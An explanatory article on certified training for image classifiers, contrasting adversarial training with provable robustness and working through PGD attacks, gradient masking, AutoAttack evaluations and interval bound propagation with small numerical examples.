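# Certified training: making neural networks provably robust without relying on a particular attack

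## The worst-case problem and the two ways to approximate it

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can later prove how they behave under small input changes. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are photographs that somebody has deliberately altered slightly. The main alternative to certified training is adversarial training, which searches for such examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Both methods start from the same optimisation problem, which is to minimise the network's error under the worst allowed input change. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for networks of useful size, so adversarial training works with an underestimate of the worst-case error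 and certified training with an overestimate.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post on DeepMind's website, gives a typical case. A classifier labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. Adding carefully calculated noise makes it label the picture as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. The noise changes no pixel by more than 0.0078. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice.

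### Stating what has to hold

In this field, the statement to be proved is called a specification. Kohli and colleagues define it as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, and they count any behaviour that breaks it as a bug. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, among other things, that a network in a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. For image classifiers, the usual specification is robustness, which requires the label to stay correct for every input in a stated set around the original picture.

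That set is the perturbation set. In most of this literature it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius:

$$S(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j\,\}$$

Choosing the set means choosing a threat model, an assumption about which changes an adversary can make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) want the set to capture which images look alike to a person, but they admit that limiting the change to each pixel is only a first attempt at this. Even this limit allows too many images to check one by one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can move by up to two brightness steps either way, the set holds 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

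A classifier $f$ returns one raw score per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest. What matters for robustness is the margin, the correct class's logit minus a rival's:

$$m_i(x') = f(x')_y - f(x')_i$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $i$ a rival. The prediction is right when the margin against every rival is positive. Training works on a smoother quantity, the loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. The standard choice is cross-entropy, and it depends on the margins alone:

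$$L(f(x'), y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i(x')}\Big)$$

Large positive margins make it nearly zero. The worst-case loss at $x$ is the highest value it takes anywhere in $S(x)$. Mądry and colleagues write robust training as the search for network parameters θ that make this worst case small on average over the data $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

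Min-max problems of this form have a long history in statistics, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to Wald. The adversary solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging picture in the set, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by adjusting the network to reduce the loss on that picture. If the whole expression were close to zero, the loss would be small for every allowed change, so none of them would fool the network.

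### Why nobody computes the inner maximum exactly

Most networks in this field use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding the worst input under that pattern is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But $n$ units can have $2^n$ patterns, and Katz and colleagues report that the obvious method, splitting the problem case by case, does lead to this exponential growth in practice. Their algorithm postpones most of the splits, and they used it to verify networks of 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size that earlier tools could handle.

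Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. One half of the proof had relied on guessing a bad input and checking it, without showing that a suitable input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange guess the on-off pattern instead. They also show that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But their proof implies that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

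*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set from the annual competition for verification tools that illustrates why exact verification is hard. Its networks encode 3-SAT puzzles, which ask whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Each variable becomes one input between 0 and 1. Some hidden units compute the conditions, and others flag any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast and exact would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Because the answers are known in advance, the networks can also be used to catch bugs in verifiers.

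Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the specification or establishes that some input violates it. The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. They quickly compute a bound on the margins, and if it is inconclusive, they split the problem, for instance into the case where some ReLU is on and the case where it is off, and bound each part again. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so users set a time limit, which makes the verifier incomplete in practice because it may run out of time before reaching an answer. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, gets 60 or 300 seconds per query.

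An incomplete verifier skips the splitting. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set, and uses it to compute a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on the margin against each rival $i$. The bound is sound, meaning that the true margin never falls below it. If the bound is positive for every rival, the network is robust at that input. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose to show that it is.

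Complete verification has become much faster since 2017. Some of the collision-avoidance queries originally took days, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The competition also included image classifiers with several million parameters and allowed 100 seconds per image. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard queries as often infeasible on a reasonable budget, and the difficulty depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) ran a state-of-the-art complete verifier on adversarially trained networks. It certified none of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Training needs far more computation than testing because it must recompute the inner maximum for every image on every pass through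 the data. That soon adds up to millions of computations, so even one second for each would be too slow.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

So both kinds of training put something cheaper in place of the worst-case loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two substitutes on either side of it:

$$L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

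On the left, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an input found by an attack, which is any procedure that searches the perturbation set for an input the network gets wrong. Its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set because it belongs to the set. The right side is the ordinary cross-entropy formula with a sound lower bound in place of each true margin. Cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls, so these lower bounds can overstate the loss but never understate it. De Palma gives the general conditions, both of which cross-entropy meets: the loss must rise with the logit of every incorrect class, and it must stay the same when the same number is added to all the logits.

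Adversarial training minimises the left side, while certified training minimises the right. Either side can be far from the middle. The right side can exceed the middle for two reasons. First, the relaxation includes outputs that the network never produces. Second, each margin gets its own worst case. The picture that most favours one rival class may differ from the picture that most favours another, but the formula counts both at once.

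The gap on the left depends on how well the attack searches, and even a strong attack can miss a failure completely. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, the research paper behind much of the DeepMind post. Their network reads a digit as an "eight". A strong attack took 200 search steps from each of ten random starting points, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and the network still read the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network reads as a "two". The left side of the inequality was therefore small at that input even though the middle was large.

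This is the old difference between testing and proof. As Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, put it, finding $n$ failures establishes that there are at least $n$, whereas security calls for some assurance that there are at most $n$. A small value on the left is a failure to find trouble. A small value on the right rules trouble out, and the argument takes three lines. Write $U$ for the right-hand side at a given input:

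1. For every $x'$ in the perturbation set, the loss at $x'$ is at most $U$.
2. If $U < \log 2$, then the terms $e^{-m_i(x')}$ add up to less than 1, so every margin $m_i(x')$ is positive.
3. The network therefore labels $x'$ correctly, whatever procedure produced $x'$.

This argument does not depend on how an attack searches for its input. Even an attack that has not been invented yet must give the network an image from the set, and the argument covers every image in that set.

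The threshold of log 2, about 0.69, is stricter than necessary. If there are nine rivals and the margin bound against each is 0.1, $U$ is about 2.2, even though every margin is provably positive. Verifiers therefore check the margin bounds directly instead of the loss. The argument also applies only to a single input. Training lowers the average of $U$ over the training images, but a low average does not certify any particular new photograph. Certifying one requires computing the bound again on that photograph with the finished network.

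### DeepMind's description of the upper bound

Kohli and colleagues present the upper-bound approach as a remedy for a flaw in adversarial testing. A search for counterexamples often overestimates how well a model meets its specification, because it can miss some of them. They cite work by several groups, including their own, on training algorithms that are "agnostic to the adversarial testing procedure", meaning that the training loss involves no attack. A guarantee can be independent of attacks in a different sense. Once a sound verifier has proved robustness at an input, the proof holds however the network was trained, even if its training loss used an attack throughout.

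They use geometry to explain how such a loss is possible. The outputs of a two-class network can be plotted on a plane, with the correct class's score on the horizontal axis and the other class's score on the vertical axis. Outputs below the diagonal are correct, and those above it are wrong. As the input ranges over the perturbation set, the output covers a region of the plane that, after several layers, is usually too complicated to describe exactly. But it is possible to draw a simple shape that is certain to contain this region. The network's true worst violation cannot exceed the violation at the point of the shape that lies furthest towards the wrong side of the diagonal. If even this point is on the correct side, the specification holds. If it is on the wrong side, the real region may cross the diagonal too, or the shape may cross it only in places the network's output never reaches.

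The post's example of an enclosure is a box, which interval bound propagation carries through the network layer by layer. To be useful in training, an enclosure must be quick to compute, and its worst violation must vary smoothly enough with the network's parameters that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can reduce it. For verification after training, Kohli and colleagues describe a slower method that trims the boxes with extra constraints. They call this method "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it may fail to prove some true things.

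### Three ways to count correct answers

Researchers in this field report up to three figures for each network, each a share of a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every attack the experimenters tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network classifies every image in the perturbation set correctly. Undecided cases lower certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues, for example, treat an image as attackable if their solvers reach no answer within the time limit.

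Mao and colleagues trained one network in their benchmark with a certified-training method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested it at a radius of 2/255, the size of the change that caused the sloth to be classified as a race car. Its standard accuracy was 78.82%, its empirical robust accuracy 67.69% and its certified accuracy 64.41%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures. For the 3.28% of images that separate them, the attacks found no error, but the verifier could not prove that none exists.

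## How adversarial training depends on the attack it uses

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image, on every pass through the data. The attack therefore has to use little compute, and the network isn't trained on any adversarial examples the attack misses. Most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard choice. They then test the finished network with the same attack, often with more steps, so a weakness in the attack can undermine both the training and the test.

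### Projected gradient descent

PGD searches for a high loss by moving uphill inside the perturbation set. For one image $x$ with label $y$, a round of training goes as follows:

1. Random start: add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises it.
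3. Projection: if a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repetition: go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
5. Training update: compute the loss on the resulting image and adjust the network's parameters θ slightly to lower it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

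where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry (or zero) and Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255. Each step needs a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so this training costs roughly eight times as much as ordinary training.

Step 5 treats the image that PGD found as the true worst case. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, supports this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has reached the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and cite their training runs as evidence instead, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

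They also checked how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the peaks were all about equally high. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

Attacks that used more computation still found more errors. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against an attack with 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

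### A failure that the gradient does not reveal

An example with a single input $x$ shows how PGD can miss an error. Suppose the network's margin is

$$m(x) = 0.2 - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.55)$$

and the original input is 0.5, with ε = 0.1. The perturbation set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The margin is flat at 0.2 up to $x = 0.55$, then falls, crosses zero at 0.59 and reaches its minimum of −0.05 at 0.6. The network is therefore wrong on every input above 0.59.

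The gradient is zero at 0.5, so a gradient-based attack that starts there never moves and ends with a margin of 0.2. Anyone relying on this attack would conclude that the network is robust at this input.

A random start helps. The sloping part, from 0.55 to 0.6, makes up a quarter of the set, and the gradient leads to 0.6 from any point on it. One random start therefore finds the failure with probability 25%, and ten independent starts find it with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Training normally uses a single start each time it visits an image, so it would miss the failure on three visits out of four.

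With more inputs, the odds can be far worse. If $x$ is replaced by the average of 100 pixels, each with an original value of 0.5 that can change by up to 0.1, the minimum is still −0.05, reached when all the pixels are at 0.6. But a random start raises some pixels and lowers others, and the changes nearly cancel. The chance that the average lands above 0.55 is less than one in $10^{17}$, so no practical number of restarts would find the slope.

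This network is contrived, and the 100,000 restarts suggest that ordinary training rarely produces anything so extreme. But PGD also misses failures in ordinary networks. The digit example from Gowal and colleagues, in which PGD missed the "two", used a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier.

### Gradient masking

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a network has bad inputs nearby but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it, and a way round each:

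- Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run says little about the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- A third group passes the image through a very long computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through it.

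Masking can also come from rounding errors in the attack's own loss. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The terms $e^{-m_i}$ in the cross-entropy then become so small that the computer stores them as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence whose highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. $e^{-200}$ is about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. When they replaced the cross-entropy with a loss based on the distances the classifier uses to make its decision, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

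Zero gradients can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports them in networks trained on voting data and traces them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. It is likely if single-step attacks beat multi-step ones, if attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it, or if random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss. It is also likely if a larger radius does not make attacks more successful, or if attacks fail on some images even when allowed to change them without limit. Other researchers then began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

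### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD is expensive, many researchers have tried to train with a single step. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, moves every pixel by the full ε at once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

If the loss is close to linear across the perturbation set, a single gradient step lands near the worst point. But nothing in the training keeps the loss linear. The update lowers the loss only where the step lands, and it can do this by bending the loss surface so that the step no longer leads to the worst inputs. The training loss then falls even though the network has become no more robust.

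*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting and described accuracy against PGD dropping suddenly to 0%, even on the training images. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around the thirteenth pass through CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell abruptly, while accuracy against FGSM jumped. Anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought that training had improved. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) links the collapse to a sudden rise in the non-linearity of the loss, which makes single-step attacks ineffective.

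One remedy that takes little compute is to check accuracy against PGD on a few training images and stop training when it drops. Another is to add random noise before the single step, but training can still collapse at larger radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several fast methods on CIFAR-10. A version of FGSM with a random start kept 43.17% accuracy under strong attacks when trained and tested at 8/255, but 0.00% at 12/255. Noise-FGSM, designed in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) to prevent this collapse, kept 30.32% at 12/255.

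Multi-step training is much less prone to this, but it can still lead to gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, cites evidence that masking can occur in TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, with some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weightings.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies re-tested published defences and found that most of the claimed robustness came from weak attacks.

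Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a network's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. They tested five defences. Adversarial training held up, but the other four fell to 10% accuracy or less. One of the four was a denoising network that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without access to the defence. They broke it by running PGD on the denoiser and the classifier as a single network.

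Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose robustness had been claimed but not proved, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy when the defence was used alone, and the seventh partly, leaving 55%. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy. This study overlaps with the one by Uesato and colleagues, since three of the four defences that Uesato and colleagues broke come from papers that Athalye and colleagues also attacked.

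Testing practice then improved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidelines for testing a defence properly. Nearly every new defence paper began to include an adaptive attack, which is designed to exploit the particular defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them.

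The table gives examples from all three studies. The "before" figures come from the original papers, except those for Uesato and colleagues, who repeated the earlier tests themselves. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Study | Defence | Images and radius | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Generative model cleans the image first | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |
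| Uesato and colleagues | Denoising network before the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Coarse coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Only the largest activations in each layer kept, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
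| Tramèr and colleagues | Error-correcting codes across several networks | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Several networks trained to differ | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Each image mixed with others before classification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The networks trained to differ show how much the attack's settings matter. The original test used ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three repeats per image as well. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to zero.

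Two of the defences made adversarial training worse. Pixel coding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone kept about 50% at the same radius. The attack used in training probably could not find the inputs that fool the network either, so the network never trained on them.

Uesato and colleagues picked four defences that they already suspected, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. But all thirteen defences in the last study had passed peer review, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only attack techniques that were already well known.

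### What held up, and how AutoAttack tests it

Multi-step adversarial training held up fairly well against these attacks. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it might subtly mask gradients, so they attacked an adversarially trained network with a gradient-free method that compares the network's outputs at nearby points. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not this attack. Athalye and colleagues also failed to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below the claimed level.

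New results were still hard to compare because each research group chose and tuned its own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a fixed test called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The test combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on

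$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z$ stands for the logits, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third highest. The top of the fraction is the smallest margin. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so the ratio stays the same and the gradient does not vanish as it can with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of nine rival classes in turn.

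The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and checks the resulting scores.

Using varied attacks matters because each attack fails badly on some networks. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% standard accuracy and 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack. It would look almost perfectly robust if tested with that attack alone, but its accuracy against all four attacks was 40.22%.

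Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore still appears to produce real robustness when tested with much better attacks than those available in 2017, although the measured accuracies are lower.

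AutoAttack is still a search, so an image that survives it may still have a nearby image that the network misclassifies. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed, whereas Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. Results for the defence that keeps only the largest activations support this. AutoAttack left one such network with 18.50% accuracy, while the attack tailored to the defence left 0.16%, although the two groups may not have tested the same trained network.

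AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool used by RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench already covered more than 120 defences and listed the best-known robust accuracy of each next to its AutoAttack result.

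Recent work has not settled how far to trust such tests. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls robustness evaluations particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and to implementation details. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that, on one network, the success of AutoAttack's version of PGD varied erratically with the radius instead of rising steadily. The true worst-case success rate cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger perturbation set contains every image in the smaller one. *Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites inflated results for defences that clean images with diffusion models, a type of image generator, from tests that used faulty gradients and a single random run.

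Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network whose developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Its developers had also certified that accuracy could not fall below 93.32% at the same perturbation radius. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%.

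## Bounding the outputs with boxes: interval bound propagation

Certifying a figure such as that 93.32% requires bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute them. It propagates a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network, layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a network trained only in the ordinary way, these bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. But they are fast enough to recompute at every training step, and training the network on them makes them much tighter.

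### From one box to the next

The perturbation set is a box, because each pixel value can move independently within its own interval. The linear part of a layer stretches and tilts this box, and the ReLUs then set any negative coordinates to zero. After several layers, the set of possible outputs, which Gowal and colleagues call the adversarial polytope, usually has a complicated, non-convex shape.

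IBP avoids computing this shape by enclosing the possible values after each layer in a new box, with sides parallel to the axes, and passing only the box to the next layer. Each box is a list of intervals, one per unit, and two rules are enough to compute it from the previous box.

One rule is for affine layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and add a vector $b$. Fully connected and convolutional layers both work this way. If the incoming box has centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ (half the width of each interval), the outgoing box has

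$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the unit furthest. A weight of −2 therefore widens the interval as much as a weight of 2.

The other rule is for activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. IBP applies the function $h$ to the lower limit $l$ and the upper limit $u$ separately:

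$$l' = h(l), \qquad u' = h(u)$$

Both rules give the narrowest intervals that are correct for the box they start from. If the incoming box contains every value the network can produce at that point, the outgoing box contains every value it can produce after the step. The first box is the perturbation set, so this holds at every layer and the final bounds are sound.

The bounds are loose because a box records how far each unit can move but not which units move together. It therefore contains combinations of values that the network never produces, and the bounds for the next layer have to cover those as well.

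An ordinary forward pass multiplies by $W$ once in each layer. IBP multiplies twice, once by $W$ for the centre and once by $|W|$ for the radius, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Computing the lower and upper limits directly would take four multiplications, because for each output limit, positive weights multiply one input limit and negative weights multiply the other.

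### A network with two hidden units

A small example shows where the looseness arises. The input is $(x_1, x_2) = (0.6, 0.2)$ with ε = 0.1, and the network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.7)$$

The margin is $h_1 - h_2$, so the prediction is right when $h_1$ is larger. The incoming box has centre (0.6, 0.2) and radius (0.1, 0.1). Both hidden units have weights of magnitude 1 on both inputs, so each unit's interval has a radius of 0.2 before the ReLU.

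| Quantity | Value at the original input | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 0.7$ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| margin $h_1 - h_2$ | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

IBP is exact for every row except the last. The true margin never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust at this input. But IBP subtracts the highest $h_2$ from the lowest $h_1$ and gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness.

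The two extremes occur at different inputs. The value $h_1 = 0.2$ occurs only at (0.5, 0.3), where $h_2$ is 0.1, and $h_2 = 0.3$ occurs only at (0.7, 0.3), where $h_1$ is 0.4. The margin is 0.1 at both inputs. No input has $x_1$ equal to both 0.5 and 0.7, but the box no longer contains any information about $x_1$, so IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent.

Plotted with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as axes, the input square becomes a diamond with its bottom tip flattened by the ReLU. This diamond fills only 58% of the area of the box around it. The worst margin in the box occurs at the corner (0.2, 0.3), which lies outside the diamond. Shapes that capture some of the dependence between the units give a tighter bound on this network but take more computation.

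The error also grows with the radius. In this network the true minimum is $0.3 - 2\varepsilon$, while the IBP bound is $0.3 - 4\varepsilon$. The network is robust at this input for every radius below 0.15, but IBP can prove this only for radii below 0.075.

### Merging the last layer with the specification

A real classifier has one logit per class. The simplest way to finish the calculation is to carry the boxes through to the logits and then assume the worst for each of them. The correct class $y$ gets its lower limit and every rival $i$ its upper limit:

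$$\hat z_y = l_y, \qquad \hat z_i = u_i \ \text{ for } i \ne y$$

These are the worst-case logits. If $\hat z_y$ is still the highest, the specification holds.

This loses some precision because the same hidden units feed all the logits. Suppose the correct class's logit in the example is $2h_1 + h_2$ and the rival's is $h_1 + 2h_2$, so the difference is still $h_1 - h_2$. With separate limits, the correct class's logit can be as low as 0.4 and the rival's as high as 1.2, which gives a bound of −0.8 on the margin. This bound uses $h_1 = 0.2$ in the correct class's logit and $h_1 = 0.6$ in the rival's.

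Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the two logits before bounding anything. The specification concerns only their difference, and the last layer is affine, so the difference is a single affine function of the last hidden layer. With $\mu$ and $r$ as the centre and radius of that layer's box, and $w_y$ and $w_i$ as the two classes' weights, the bound on the margin is

$$\underline{m}_i = (w_y - w_i)^\top \mu - |w_y - w_i|^\top r + b_y - b_i$$

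In the example this brings the bound back up to −0.1.

In practice, the gain from merging the last layer depends on the size of the network. Gowal and colleagues trained three sizes of network on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, ten times each, and measured verified error, the share of test images without a certificate. With a simpler loss than the one they finally chose, merging the last layer lowered the median verified error of the smallest network from 30.09% to 26.21%, and that of the largest only from 18.32% to 18.03%.

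### Turning the bound into a training loss

The training loss is the upper bound on the worst-case loss from the first section, with IBP supplying the margin bounds $\underline{m}_i$. With two classes it reduces to the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. In the two-unit example it comes to:

- 0.554 for the original input, where the margin is 0.3
- 0.644 for the true worst case, where the margin is 0.1
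- 0.744 for the IBP bound of −0.1

Adversarial training with a perfect attack would minimize the middle value, the worst-case loss over the perturbation set. IBP training instead minimizes the last value, an upper bound on that loss, even though no input in the set produces a loss that high.

IBP has the speed and smoothness that Kohli and colleagues require of a bound used in training. It consists of multiplications, additions, absolute values and activation functions, which are smooth apart from occasional kinks, so standard software can compute the gradient of the bound as it does for an ordinary loss. In the example, the upper limit of $h_2$ is its weight on $x_1$ times 0.7, plus its weight on $x_2$ times 0.3, minus 0.7. Raising the weight on $x_1$ by a small amount therefore lowers the margin bound by 0.7 times that amount, so gradient descent will reduce the weight.

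Gowal and colleagues combine this loss with the ordinary one:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{fit}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{spec}}$$

$L_{\text{fit}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image and $L_{\text{spec}}$ is the cross-entropy on the IBP bounds. Training begins with κ = 1, so at first the network learns only to classify ordinary images. The weight then falls gradually, and a final value of ½ worked well on all the datasets tested. For any κ above zero, the combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The certificates still hold because the verifier computes them separately on the finished network.

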